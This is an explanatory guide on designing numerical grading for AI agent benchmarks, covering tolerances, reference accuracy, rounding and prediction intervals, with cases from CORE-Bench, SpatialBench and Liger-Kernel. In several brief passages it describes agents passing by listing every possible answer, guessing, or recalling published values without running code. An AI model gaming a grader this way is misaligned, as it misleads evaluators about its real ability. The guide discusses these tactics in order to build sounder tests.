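None of these agents made a mistake. The list is an extreme case, with a condition number of about 10¹⁶. The possible answers for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, so any sensible tolerance gives the same grade under all three meanings. A builder who asks for well-conditioned quantities therefore rarely has to choose among the meanings.

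Where the choice does matter, the exact result suits questions about mathematics, such as the value of an integral, because the agent can always use more precision. The output of a named program suits a reproduction task, as long as the prompt names the program and the agent can run it in the same environment. Most builders probably mean the set of acceptable outputs. Similarly, for tasks where an agent changes the state of a system, Zhu and colleagues ask that the stored ground truth include every state a successful agent could reach. Builders usually can't list every acceptable number, so they approximate the set with a reference value and a tolerance. For example, a tolerance of 1 around the stored 1 accepts all three sums in the table, but it also accepts 0.5, which no order of addition produces.

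### Quantities that make poor answers

Some quantities turn a tiny difference between correct runs into a different answer, or carry arbitrary labels that a grader may mistake for content.

| Poor answer | Why correct runs disagree | Stable replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of floating-point output | One changed bit gives an unrelated hash | A norm of the array and a few chosen entries, with a tolerance |
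| Trailing digits | They consist mostly of rounding error | The leading digits that correct variants share |
| Winner of a near tie | A small difference swaps the top two | Both scores, or the gap between them |
| Iteration count | The stopping rule may trigger a step earlier or later | The converged value, to a stated accuracy |
| Cluster labels | The numbering is arbitrary, and borderline items move | Overlap with a reference group |
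| End state of a chaotic simulation | Rounding errors grow until they fill the whole range | A long-run average, or the state after a few steps |

Hashes work well for input files, text and whole numbers, but not for floating-point output, because the distance between two hashes doesn't show how much the outputs differ, so a grader can't apply a tolerance. The norm (the square root of the sum of squares) changes only slightly when the entries change slightly, but it stays the same if a program returns the right entries in the wrong order. Checking a few entries at fixed positions catches most of these ordering errors.

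When two results nearly tie, the gap between them needs an absolute tolerance, because subtracting nearly equal numbers magnifies the relative error. The builder can also keep asking which result wins, and choose a comparison in which the gap is many times larger than the variation between runs.

Two correct clustering programs may label the same group differently, one as 0 and the other as 3. *SpatialBench* grades some tasks by comparing the members of two sets. It uses their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Several of its tasks accept a similarity of 0.5 or more. Two sets of equal size reach 0.5 when they share two thirds of their members, so this threshold allows members near a border to change groups, but it also allows quite a lot of error.

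For a chaotic system, a question can ask for a statistic such as the long-run average. The logistic map has a long-run average of 1/2, and its values have a variance of 1/8. Successive values are uncorrelated, so the average over N steps has a standard deviation of about 0.354/√N, or 0.0035 for 10,000 steps. Two correct double-precision programs can therefore produce completely different 10,000th values but averages that match to about two decimal places. A question can also ask for the value after 20 steps, when the error is still tiny.

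Counts are usually safe answers, and a builder can estimate the risk that rounding will change one. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate results from astrophysics papers. In one task, the expected answer is 864,268, the number of stars in a catalogue that meet certain criteria and lie within 250 parsecs of the Sun, measured along the plane of the galaxy. If the stars are spread roughly evenly over that disc, about 6,900 of them lie in each parsec near its edge. A relative error of 10⁻⁷ in the distances, which is typical of single precision, shifts the edge by 0.000025 parsecs and moves 0.17 stars across it on average. Requiring an exact match could therefore fail an occasional correct answer computed in single precision, but hardly ever one computed in double precision.

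Another option is to ask for a conclusion that many methods reach. One *SpatialBench* question asks which of two cell populations separates more strongly along the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. A single cell's coordinate on that axis would be a poor answer, because the choice of positive end is arbitrary, so two correct programs may return opposite signs.

### Why rounding the answer does not help

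Asking for two decimal places hides most small differences between runs but enlarges the rest. For example, two correct runs might give 0.8447 and 0.8452, which differ by 0.0005. Rounded, they become 0.84 and 0.85, a difference twenty times as large, and a grader that requires an exact match would treat them as different answers.

How often this happens follows from the spacing. Rounding to multiples of h puts a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring multiples, so the boundaries are also h apart. Two results that differ by d, with d smaller than h, round differently exactly when a boundary falls between them. If the results could lie anywhere relative to the boundaries, the probability is

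d / h = 0.0005 / 0.01 = 5%.

Over 20 independent questions, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Coarser rounding makes mismatches rarer but lets more wrong answers pass. With h = 0.1, the chance per question falls from 5% to 0.5%, but every answer between 0.85 and 0.95 rounds to 0.9.

Rounding rules also differ. Python's `round(0.125, 2)` gives 0.12 because it rounds exact ties to the even digit, while a spreadsheet gives 0.13. It is simpler to ask for the unrounded number and accept any answer within the tolerance. If the agent must round, for instance to fill in a published table, the tolerance around an unrounded reference value has to increase by h/2, half the rounding step, because rounding can move the answer by up to that much.

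### What the prompt has to fix

The choice of method often changes an answer far more than rounding does. For the eight measurements 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 ms, NumPy's `std` divides the sum of squared deviations by n and gives a standard deviation of 2 ms. The `std` method in pandas, another Python library, divides by n − 1 and gives 2.14 ms, which is 7% higher. Both definitions are standard.

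"Report the standard deviation of the measurements" therefore has no single answer. A better version would be: "Using the supplied container, compute the sample standard deviation of `times.csv`, dividing by n − 1, in double precision. Write it in milliseconds, unrounded, as one number in `answer.txt`." A task that draws random numbers also needs a seed. Each detail closes off a different way to fail honest work:

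- Method covers the formula and every choice that moves the result by more than the tolerance, such as how to treat missing values.
- Precision tells the agent whether single precision or a mode such as TF32 is acceptable. If the prompt leaves this open, the tolerance has to cover them.
- Units include the choice between a fraction and a percentage. No reasonable tolerance reconciles 0.912 with 91.2.
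- Digits should be a minimum, such as six significant digits, so that a display setting does not round the answer first.
- A seed has a definite meaning only together with a generator. With seed 0, the first number from NumPy's older generator is 0.5488, and from its newer one 0.6370.
- Software versions matter whenever a default has changed, as with `sum` in Python. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating tool and package versions in the prompt.

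The question also needs to define the form of the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a capable agent may fail because it saved the script elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Leaving out the order of several numbers can cause the same problem. One task that Ye and colleagues print asks for a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, but the expected output lists the median, the 95th percentile, and then the 5th. They shortened the instructions for print, so the full prompt may well give the order. If it didn't, agents would fail for listing the 5th percentile before the 95th.

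The best-documented failures of this kind come from LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*. LatchBio, which built the benchmark, gave human experts only the prompt and the data for each of 159 tasks and graded their answers as it would an agent's. Six experts reproduced 94 of the expected answers. LatchBio then gave the 65 failed tasks to a different, larger group, who solved 21 of them.

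In one task, the agent had to measure how strongly inflammation in two types of brain cell was correlated in old and young animals. The expected rank correlations were 0.32 at 90 weeks of age and −0.17 at 4 weeks, while the expert got 0.14 and 0.29. Both analyses supported the same biological interpretation, although their correlations at 4 weeks had opposite signs. The prompt didn't specify how to divide a mixed list of genes into two signatures, whether a gene could belong to both, how to normalise the data, which radius made cells neighbours, or whether to pool tissue sections. With just two options for each of these five choices, there are 32 possible analyses.

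Another task asked for the correlation between two genes in the bone-rich part of a tissue sample. The reference answer was 0.62, but the expert got 0.8514 because the result depended heavily on normalisation. LatchBio attributes the mismatch to a tolerance that was too narrow, but a tolerance wide enough to include both numbers would accept anything from about 0.38 to 0.86. It would be better to specify the normalisation in the prompt, or to grade only the conclusion that the genes are strongly co-expressed.

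The 44 unsolved tasks were not all ambiguous. Some experts had too little time, and some made mistakes. LatchBio included ten tasks solved in the first round as a control, and the new experts failed two of them. Agents' scores rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points when LatchBio kept only the 115 solved tasks, but this selection probably removed some hard but fair tasks along with the defective ones. One expert's success doesn't show that a task is well specified, because another expert might reach a different answer with an equally good method. Anthropic sets a stricter test, in which two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. It also says that if a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard for the model. CORE-Bench had underspecified tasks as well.

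### What each fixed detail costs

Specifying a detail in the prompt takes that decision away from the agent, and sometimes the task was meant to test that decision. Analysts of spatial biology data discard cells in which the instrument detected too few genes. For some of these technologies, a reasonable minimum is between 5 and 20 genes, far lower than is usual for ordinary single-cell data. *SpatialBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 typically chose 10, while the other models typically chose 100 or 200. Opus solved 21.7% of the quality-control tasks, and the GPT and Grok models solved 10% to 13%. With 20 such tasks the difference is uncertain, but a prompt that gave the threshold would have removed the judgement on which the models differed. The prompt can instead leave the threshold out, and the grader can accept any cell count in the range that thresholds from 5 to 20 produce.

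*BixBench-Verified-50* took a similar approach in revising a computational biology benchmark. It removed or reworded unclear questions and corrected some expected answers, but left out details that a competent expert should be able to supply. This works if the details experts would supply all lead to the same answer within the tolerance. If two defensible choices give answers further apart than that, the question has to specify one or ask for another quantity.

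A task can be hard even when its prompt is detailed. For one of their tasks, Ye and colleagues specify the division of space into cells, the force law and the method for distant particles, but still give it their highest difficulty rating, which means several weeks of work for a human expert. The agent still has to implement the method. However, the printed prompt gives one length scale only as an example, so an agent could choose another and get a slightly different result.

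Data files can fix the values a question depends on without laying out the solution. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and revise scientific tasks. One example asks for the structural class of the crystal CsPbBr₃. The agent gets the radii of the ions in one file and the classification rules in another, so it can't fail for using a different table of radii. It still has to work out which quantities to compute, because the question gives no formulas. After several agents attempt each task, a judge model assesses whether the question and data support a well-defined answer. This assessment is separate from the agents' success rate, because a low rate alone could mean either that the task is hard or that it is ambiguous.

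Some questions can leave the method open because something outside the analysis determines the answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* mentions CASP, a long-running competition that compares predicted protein structures with unpublished crystal structures. Competitors can use any prediction method because the measured structure does not depend on it.

Full specification has another drawback. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, so high scores may overstate what agents can do in messier settings. A builder may then want to test vague requests directly. *AM-Bench* (2026) starts from 48 complete tasks and makes six underspecified variants of each, 288 in all. Keeping the complete version for comparison makes such a test informative,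 because it shows whether the agent could do the work when nothing was missing.

### Guesses and recalled values

A well-defined answer is still a poor test if an agent can supply it without running anything. Suppose an agent guesses blindly and evenly over a plausible range of width R. A tolerance of ±τ accepts a window of width 2τ, so if the window lies inside the range, the guess passes with probability

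2τ / R.

If an accuracy could plausibly lie between 0.70 and 0.95, the range R is 0.25, and a tolerance of τ = 0.01 accepts 8% of blind guesses. If an agent instead makes informed guesses, with errors normally distributed around zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same tolerance accepts about 16% of them. For the bone correlation, a tolerance of ±0.24 would have accepted 48% of blind guesses between 0 and 1.

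Some of the stable replacements are easier to guess than the numbers they replace. An agent that guesses which of two populations separates more will be right half the time, and 45 of the 146 tasks in *SpatialBench* are multiple choice. *SpatialBench* tested its tasks by telling agents to exploit shortcuts or answer from prior knowledge, and removed the tasks they could solve this way. Requiring several answers from one analysis also helps. An agent with an 8% chance of guessing each of three independent numbers would get all three right about once in 2,000 attempts, though an estimate and the limits of its interval are far from independent. The prompt should also require a single value per field. Zhu and colleagues found that a customer-service benchmark let agents pass by listing every possible answer, which overstated performance by 40%.

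A builder can measure how often guessing succeeds by taking the tools away. Ye and colleagues stopped seven models from running code and forced them to give a best guess for every task. The models passed between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time. These rates include both guesses and answers remembered from training, and Ye and colleagues caution that they are not a strict upper limit on contamination.

An agent can pass by recalling the published value, without running the code, if that value lies within the tolerance. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.912 and the builder's own run gives 0.905. An agent that repeats the paper's number passes at a tolerance of ±0.01 and fails at ±0.003. But if correct runs vary by 0.005, the tighter tolerance will also fail some agents that ran the code correctly. Changing the question is then safer. The builder can hold out a different part of the data or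 alter a parameter until the new answer differs from the published value by much more than the tolerance.

That is impossible when the published result is itself the reference value, as in the tasks of Ye and colleagues. They give agents the paper with the relevant numbers masked. A language model does the masking for less than $5 per paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.46 in a single run with the numbers visible, against an average of 0.19 with them masked. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not score higher with the numbers visible, so the size of the problem depends on the model. Masking can't remove results that a model memorized in training.

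Their prompt also forbids guessing and tells agents to return `None` for any result they can't compute. A grader should accept `None` as a validly formatted answer but give it no credit. If the required format allows only a number, an agent whose program crashed can't fill in the field honestly.

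## Getting a reference value accurate enough to grade against

Once a question has a defined answer, the builder has to compute it, and that computation has its own error. The grader measures only how far an answer is from the stored reference value, so an error in that value shifts the whole range of accepted answers.

Suppose a paper prints an accuracy of 0.91, the unrounded value is 0.9149, and the builder stores 0.91 with a tolerance of 0.01. The grader accepts anything from 0.90 to 0.92. A correct run that gives 0.9205 fails, although it is 0.0056 from the unrounded value, while a wrong answer of 0.901 passes, although it is 0.0139 away. In general, if the reference value is off by e, a tolerance of τ leaves only τ − e for variation between correct runs on one side and accepts errors up to τ + e on the other.

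### Two references that were worse than the answers

One element of the RMSNorm gradient shows how bad this can get. Shi computed it in three ways:

| Program | Value |
|---|---|
| PyTorch reference in bf16 | 0.0018158 |
| Liger kernel under test | 0.00146484 |
| Double-precision reference | about 0.00146491 |

The PyTorch value is 24% too high, while the kernel's value is as close to the double-precision result as bf16 allows. PyTorch's default tolerances for bf16 are rtol = 0.016 and atol = 10⁻⁵, which allow a difference of about 0.000039 here. The difference is 0.00035, nine times as much, so the kernel fails the check. It would pass with an rtol of about 0.19, but such a loose check would be nearly useless. PyTorch computed the reference in bf16, whereas kernels of this kind usually sum in single precision and round to bf16 at the end. For RMSNorm and for rotary embeddings (which encode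 word positions), the default check rejected every correct run in both 16-bit formats.

In the other case, the reference program stopped too early. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write physics simulations for GPUs, compares most outputs with those of an expert's program. One task, `mc_r`, advances a fluid by one step, which requires solving two systems of equations for the pressure. The task allows the iterative solver to stop at a relative residual of 10⁻⁴. The relative residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation when the returned solution is put back in, divided by the size of the right-hand side.

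The expert's program also stopped at 10⁻⁴, so every submission used at least 0.53 of the tolerance on one check. The two correct submissions closest to failing used 0.56 and 0.60. When Sun and colleagues solved the reference to 10⁻⁶, these fractions fell to 0.18 and 0.29. When they also solved one of the submissions to 10⁻⁶, its fraction fell to 0.001, so rounding had contributed almost nothing.

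The check measures the root of the summed squared differences over a whole array. If the errors of the reference and the submission are unrelated, they combine like the sides of a right triangle, and this accounts for the original scores:

| Submission's own error | √(0.53² + own error²) | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The reference had a larger error than either submission. For comparison, the median correct submission on tasks of this type used 0.027 of its tolerance. A looser tolerance would not have been a good remedy for `mc_r`, because a planted error that stopped the solver at 10⁻² scored only 1.07 on one set of inputs. It is better to solve the reference more tightly than the task requires of the agent, as Sun and colleagues suggest.

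### Running the computation in higher precision

If rounding is the main source of error, the simplest improvement is to run the reference program in a wider format. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent-written kernels for Huawei's AI processors, converts the floating-point inputs to double precision and computes the reference on a CPU. Double precision also prevents overflow and underflow that a narrower format might cause in the reference.

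The conversion has to start from the inputs the agent's program receives. If the agent gets an array in bf16, the builder should widen that array rather than go back to the original data, because the agent can't recover the digits lost in rounding to bf16.

Gao and colleagues convert the result back to the output's format before comparing. For the RMSNorm element, this would turn 0.00146491 into 0.00146484 and bring the kernel's error to zero. But as with answers rounded to two decimal places, the reference and a good kernel may round in different directions, so the tolerance has to cover the whole gap between adjacent representable values, which in bf16 is up to 0.78% of the value. Gao and colleagues allow ten times that for a single entry.

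A double-precision reference is usually accurate enough for grading work in single precision or the 16-bit formats, but the builder can check by recomputing it with more digits. Shi did this for 40 reference outputs, on 20 inputs each, using 100-digit arithmetic. To allow for error in the reference, Shi's checker widens each output's calculated error bound by about 1 part in 33,000, plus a tiny fraction of the value itself. The largest difference between the original and recomputed values was 0.003% of that allowance.

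If the agent works in double precision, the reference value may need higher precision. In Python, `math.fsum` adds a list as if with unlimited precision and rounds once at the end, so it returns 2 for the earlier list 10^16, 1, −10^16, 1. For other calculations, the mpmath library works with as many digits as the user requests.

Higher precision removes only rounding error. For `mc_r`, a double-precision solver that stopped at a residual of 10⁻⁴ would have been about as far off as the single-precision one. Higher precision also doesn't remove the error from too large a time step in a simulation or too few sample points in an integral. Nor does a better reference fix a badly chosen tolerance. When Shi set tolerances from a small batch of ordinary inputs, the checks rejected 19.9% of the correct Liger runs with the PyTorch reference and 18.0% with the double-precision one.

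### Running the same precision on another device

A builder may also run the reference in the agent's own number format on a different device. This is a poor source of the correct value because the reference is then about as inaccurate as the answer. If their errors are unrelated and have the same typical size, the difference between the reference and the answer is typically 1.4 times as large as either error. A CPU is not automatically the more accurate device, either. Shi found that PyTorch's single-precision square root on a CPU did not return the correctly rounded result for 17% of 65,544 inputs.

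A same-precision run is more useful for measuring how much error the format makes unavoidable, which is how Gao and colleagues use it. Their checker first tests the relative error against the double-precision reference. Some correct outputs fail this test because the true value is tiny or because cancellation has destroyed the leading digits. If all the failing entries are of these two kinds, the checker runs the reference program again on a CPU in the kernel's own precision. It counts the errors in both outputs, separately for each kind, and requires

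errors in the kernel's output / max(errors in the CPU's output, 1) ≤ 2.

In bf16, for example, an entry counts as tiny if the reference is below 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, and as an error if it is off by more than 2⁻¹⁶. If the CPU run has 30 such errors, the kernel may have up to 60. The CPU run only sets this limit, and the checker still uses the double-precision result to decide what counts as an error. But a CPU program that handles cancellation poorly will have more errors, which raises the limit for the kernel.

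### Answers known in advance

Some problems have a formula for the answer. The formula still needs evaluating with enough digits, but it has no stopping rule or step size that could introduce an error. Such a formula is the best reference for a question about mathematics, provided the agent can't look it up.

A builder can also use a manufactured solution, which means choosing the solution first and then constructing a problem that has it. For a system of equations Ax = b, the builder picks x*, computes b = Ax* and gives the agent only A and b. Sun and colleagues do this for a pressure problem on a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 cells, where x* is a ramp with random noise added. The agent can read the code that builds the practice problem, so the final check uses a different seed and a differently shaped solid obstacle in the fluid.

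Even here x* may not be the exact solution of the problem the agent gets, because b goes through rounding. Take the equations

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

which a builder could manufacture from x = y = 1. If the data file stores 2.0001 as 2.000, the exact solution of the stored equations is x = 2, y = 0. The system is badly conditioned, so an error of 1 part in 20,000 in one input changes both unknowns by 100%. Sun and colleagues avoid comparing with x* and check the residual of the agent's solution, which stays meaningful when b contains a small rounding error. This is a weaker requirement. In the unrounded example, x = 0, y = 2 has a relative residual of only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

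Certified values are answers that an outside body has carefully computed. The best-known collection is the *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* from NIST, the United States' standards institute. It began with 58 data sets for summary statistics, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. For the linear procedures, NIST carried 500 digits through every calculation. Nonlinear regression can't be solved directly in this way, so NIST certified the best available solutions after confirming them with at least two algorithms and two software packages. In 2003 NIST added six data sets for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random-sampling methods, using a model whose exact answers can be calculated from formulas.

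Users of these data sets usually report the log relative error,

LRE = −log₁₀(|x − c| / |c|),

where x is the program's answer and c the certified value. It is roughly the number of correct significant digits. If c = 0.905 and x = 0.9051, the relative error is 0.00011 and the LRE is 3.96. Requiring an LRE above k is the same as setting atol = 0 and rtol = 10⁻ᵏ, apart from an answer exactly on the boundary. It therefore has the usual weakness of relative tolerances near zero. Stata, which makes a statistics package of the same name, uses the absolute error when the certified value is zero and caps the score at 15. *How good are MatLab, Octave and Scilab for Computational Modelling* (2012) counts any score between 0 and 1 as zero correct digits.

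NIST's *Nonlinear Regression* says a good program should score above 4, except where the certified value is essentially zero. It does not count finding a different local minimum, a solution better than all its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall, as a failure. NIST advises restarting the program close to the solution it found and checking that it stops there again, to distinguish such a minimum from a numerical breakdown. A grader that stores only the certified value would fail this valid result unless the question asks for the best overall fit or fixes the starting point.

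A certified value can also be too exact for any ordinary program to match. Three of the analysis-of-variance data sets contain numbers such as 1,000,000,000,000.4. Double precision stores this as 1,000,000,000,000.40002441, because neighbouring doubles are about 0.00012 apart at that size. This rounding error matters because the data vary only in their trailing digits, and it is 1 part in 4,096 of a difference of 0.1. Stata scored between 4.2 and 4.4 on these data sets, and its developers knew of no double-precision package that had scored above 4.6. When they multiplied the data by 10, which made every value a whole number that a double can hold exactly, Stata scored 15 on all three. A grader that required six correct digits on the original data would fail every honest agent that used double precision.

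The certified values make weak questions for an agent because they are public and the agent may remember them. They are more useful for testing the builder's own reference program before it runs on the real data. However, NIST's *Linear Regression* warns that a program that gets all these data sets right may still fail on someone else's data.

### Grading for accuracy or for agreement

The best reference is usually the one closest to the exact result. But if the task is to match the output of a named program, the reference value has to include that program's rounding errors, and a more accurate answer can be a worse match.

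Shi describes such a case in the Liger-Kernel library. GEGLU is an operation in some language models, and the usual implementation, from the company Hugging Face, rounds one intermediate value to a 16-bit format. Liger's kernel skipped that rounding and was more accurate. The developers then changed the kernel to round as Hugging Face does. Shi compared the versions before and after the change on 80 inputs:

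- Shi's own check, which grades for accuracy, passed both versions every time.
- A tolerance around the PyTorch reference failed the old version and passed the new one on 74 inputs. It failed the new version on the other 6.

The old kernel was accurate but disagreed with the standard implementation, so both verdicts on it are correct. Agreement matters in reproduction tasks, and also when a new component has to replace an old one without changing a model's outputs. If the grader checks agreement but the prompt doesn't mention it, an agent loses marks for improving on the original program's arithmetic.

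To grade for agreement, the builder should run the trusted program in its original format and environment, and repeat the run to see how much the result varies. Running it in double precision would remove the roundings the agent has to match. A middle course is to write the important roundings into the specification and leave the order of additions open. Shi's checker has a mode of this kind, but for GEGLU it calculated a range so wide that it accepted both versions.

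### Checking the reference before storing it

When the goal is accuracy, the builder can estimate the error in the reference value by computing the value twice and making the main source of error much smaller the second time.

1. Load the inputs exactly as the agent's program will receive them.
2. Run the reference program at the planned settings.
3. Run it again with a wider format, a solver tolerance 100 times smaller, or half the step size, depending on where the error comes from. If several sources matter, refine each of them in a separate run.
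4. Take the difference d between the two results. If it is more than a tenth of the tolerance, refine further and compare the last two runs.
5. Store the finer result at full precision, together with both sets of settings and the difference.

Limiting d to one tenth of the tolerance is a convention, but it keeps the shift in the accepted range small. If the builder has not chosen the tolerance yet, the same rule means it should be at least 10d.

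The difference mostly reflects the error of the coarser run. If refining multiplies the error by a factor q below 1 and leaves its sign alone, the error that remains in the finer run is

d · q / (1 − q).

With a solver tolerance 100 times smaller, q is about 1/100 and the remaining error is about d/99. If a method's error is proportional to its step size, halving the step gives q = 1/2, so the finer run is still off by d.

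The original `mc_r` reference would have failed this check because the solutions at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ differ by about 0.53 of the tolerance. If the error shrinks in proportion to the residual, the solution at 10⁻⁶ is off by about 0.005 of the tolerance. Another run at 10⁻⁸, probably in double precision, would confirm this estimate. If d does not shrink as the settings get finer, the quantity may be chaotic or lie at a threshold, and the builder should change the question.

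Two runs of one program can agree exactly and both be wrong, for example if the program reads the wrong column or leaves out a term. An independent calculation can expose such a mistake, so it helps to follow NIST and use a second algorithm and a second software package. Sun and colleagues checked their GPU references against plain serial programs. In Shi's work, one specification described a bf16 multiplication as a single-precision one, and the checker rejected correct kernels until an audit found the error.

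## Setting a tolerance from repeated runs and expert judgement

Correct answers vary even when the reference value is perfect, so the tolerance has to cover that variation. The most direct way to measure the variation is to run the computation several times.

### Prediction intervals

Suppose n correct runs have a mean x̄ and a standard deviation s (dividing by n − 1). A prediction interval is a range that should contain the result of one more run with a chosen probability. If the results follow a normal distribution, the interval is

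x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new run and the 1/n for the error in the mean. The factor t is large when n is small, because a few runs give only a rough idea of the true standard deviation.

For three runs and a probability of 95%, t is 4.303 and the square root of 1 + 1/3 is 1.155, so the half-width is about 4.97s, where s is the sample standard deviation of the runs. If the runs give accuracies of 0.8412, 0.8397 and 0.8405, the mean is 0.84047 and s is 0.00075. The half-width is then about 0.0037, and the grader accepts answers from 0.8367 to 0.8442.

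Almost five standard deviations may look wasteful, but narrower rules fail far more honest work when they rest on three runs:

| Accepted range | Later correct runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 95% prediction interval, mean ± 4.97s | 5% |
| Mean ± 3s | 12% |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean, ± 2.48s | 16% |
| Mean ± 2s | 23% |
| Lowest to highest of the three runs | 50% |

Using the confidence interval as the tolerance is an easy mistake, because statistics packages print it by default. The interval shows where the long-run average probably lies, and a single new run can easily fall outside it.

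The 5% is an average over all the sets of three runs a builder might get. In about one set in ten, the runs are so close together that s is below 0.32 times the true standard deviation. The stored interval then extends less than 1.6 true standard deviations to each side, and more than 11% of correct answers fail for as long as the question is in use. In another one in ten, the runs are so far apart that the interval extends more than 7.5 true standard deviations to each side, which lets many wrong answers pass.

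The method does not work for a deterministic program. If all three runs give 0.8404672, s is zero and the interval contains only that number. An agent then fails if its processor gives 0.8404672000001 or if it reports the rounded value 0.8405.

### The CORE-Bench regrading

*CORE-Bench* (2024) used three manual reproductions of each paper's results to set 95% prediction intervals, and counted a task as solved only if all the agent's answers fell within them. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so any numerical answer among the other 164 had an interval of zero width, which amounts to exact matching. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes CORE-Bench's grading as exact matching and criticises many of the tasks for giving too little detail about the required format.

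This caused little visible trouble while agents were weak. The best accuracy was around 20% when the builders created the benchmark, so most failures were real. In late November 2025, the maintainers reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it scored 78%. He told the maintainers about several grading errors.

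The maintainers spent three days checking his results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives two causes for the grading errors. Some intervals had failed on fully deterministic results, so the grader penalised small floating-point differences. Other tasks were underspecified, and the grader rejected valid interpretations of them. The maintainers read Opus 4.5's responses to all eight affected tasks and accepted them. They also removed a ninth task, because the paper's code downloads a data set from an address that no longer works.

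The new scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and the corrections raised it to 95%. The agent still failed two tasks, in which it could not resolve a package dependency or did not identify the right results.

The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 77.78% before the manual check and 95.5% after it, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. Adding the eight regraded tasks to the original 35 passes gives 43, one more than the 42 on the leaderboard. The numbers fit if the agent had already passed one of the eight, or if it had passed the task that the maintainers then removed. In the second case, the pass would probably have been false, since the task's data were no longer available. The leaderboard and the maintainers' account don't show which explanation is correct, or how many of the eight tasks involved floating-point differences.

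The maintainers recommend manually checking the last unsolved tasks of a benchmark, because grader bugs are often the reason they remain unsolved. This is good advice, but checking only failed tasks can raise the score and never lower it. The account does not mention a similar check of the 35 passes. A builder who wants to know how often the grader wrongly fails or wrongly passes an answer also has to read a sample of the passing answers.

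### A floor for rounding and reported digits

The repair is to add terms to the half-width that do not vanish when the runs agree:

τ = t · s · √(1 + 1/n) + h/2 + f.

Here h is the agent's rounding step, and f allows for numerical differences between machines. For the deterministic program, s is zero. If the agent may report four decimal places, h is 0.0001, so the tolerance is 0.00005 + f and 0.8405 passes. For the three noisy runs, the same rounding increases the half-width only from 0.0037 to 0.0038. If the reference value is a rounded number from a paper, the tolerance must also include half of the paper's rounding step.

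Nadgir and colleagues set a minimum tolerance in a prompt for reproducing papers. The prompt requires the reproduced value at full precision, which is then rounded to the number of decimal places in the paper. If the rounded value differs from the paper's by more than 100,000 times machine epsilon (about 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹), the prompt requires two more runs and a 95% prediction interval.

That floor is ample for well-conditioned sums in double precision. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that reordering a million random numbers changed their sum by at most 4 × 10⁻¹³. The floor is far too small for single precision, where one rounding can change a number near 1 by 6 × 10⁻⁸. Putting the machine epsilon of single precision into the same formula makes the floor too large, because 100,000 times that epsilon is 0.012, which is more than a percentage point on an accuracy score. The builder therefore has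 to choose a factor that suits both the format and the calculation.

Rounding before the comparison can also make such a small floor ineffective. If a paper prints 0.84 and a newer machine gives 0.8451 on every run, the new value rounds to 0.85 and the comparison fails. Two more runs would not help, because identical results give an interval of zero width. Without rounding, the difference is 0.0051, which is within the 0.0052 allowed by adding half the paper's rounding step (0.005) to a floor f of 0.0002.

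The value being tested must also come from outside the runs used to compute the interval. The prompt's test is whether the reproduced value falls within the interval. If that value comes from one of the three runs behind the interval, it always passes, because no value in a sample of three can lie more than about 1.15 sample standard deviations from the mean, and the interval extends further than that. Testing whether the paper's value falls within the interval is more informative.

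### Runs on one machine

Three runs on the builder's workstation use the same processor, thread count and libraries, so the spread of their results doesn't measure how much the result would vary if any of these changed.

Suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.0005 between runs on one machine and 0.002 between machines. If the builder makes three runs on one machine and finds s = 0.0005, the half-width is 0.0025, and about 39% of correct answers from other machines fail. One run on each of three machines takes the same amount of computation, but would typically give a half-width of about 0.010 and return the average false-failure rate to 5%.

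Runs should therefore differ in everything the prompt leaves open. If the agent must use a supplied container, the library versions stay fixed and only the hardware needs to vary. If the agent installs its own packages, the builder's runs should cover several plausible versions. For a program that is deterministic on each machine, the largest difference between machines is a starting point for f.

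Anthropic recommends that each task have a reference solution, a known working output that passes all its graders. This is a useful test of the task, but it won't catch a tolerance of zero if the output and the reference value come from the same machine. To catch that, the builder has to rerun the solution on a different machine.

### Several answers that must all be right

A 5% false-failure rate grows quickly when a task has several questions and the agent needs all of them. With five independent questions, an agent that makes no mistakes passes with probability

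0.95⁵ = 77%.

Answers from one run are often related, for instance when they all depend on the same trained model. The pass rate is then between 77% and 95%. The effect on CORE-Bench scores is limited because so few of the benchmark's answers vary. If an agent answered all 17 of the varying questions correctly, a grader that rejects 5% of correct answers would mark 0.85 of them wrong on average.

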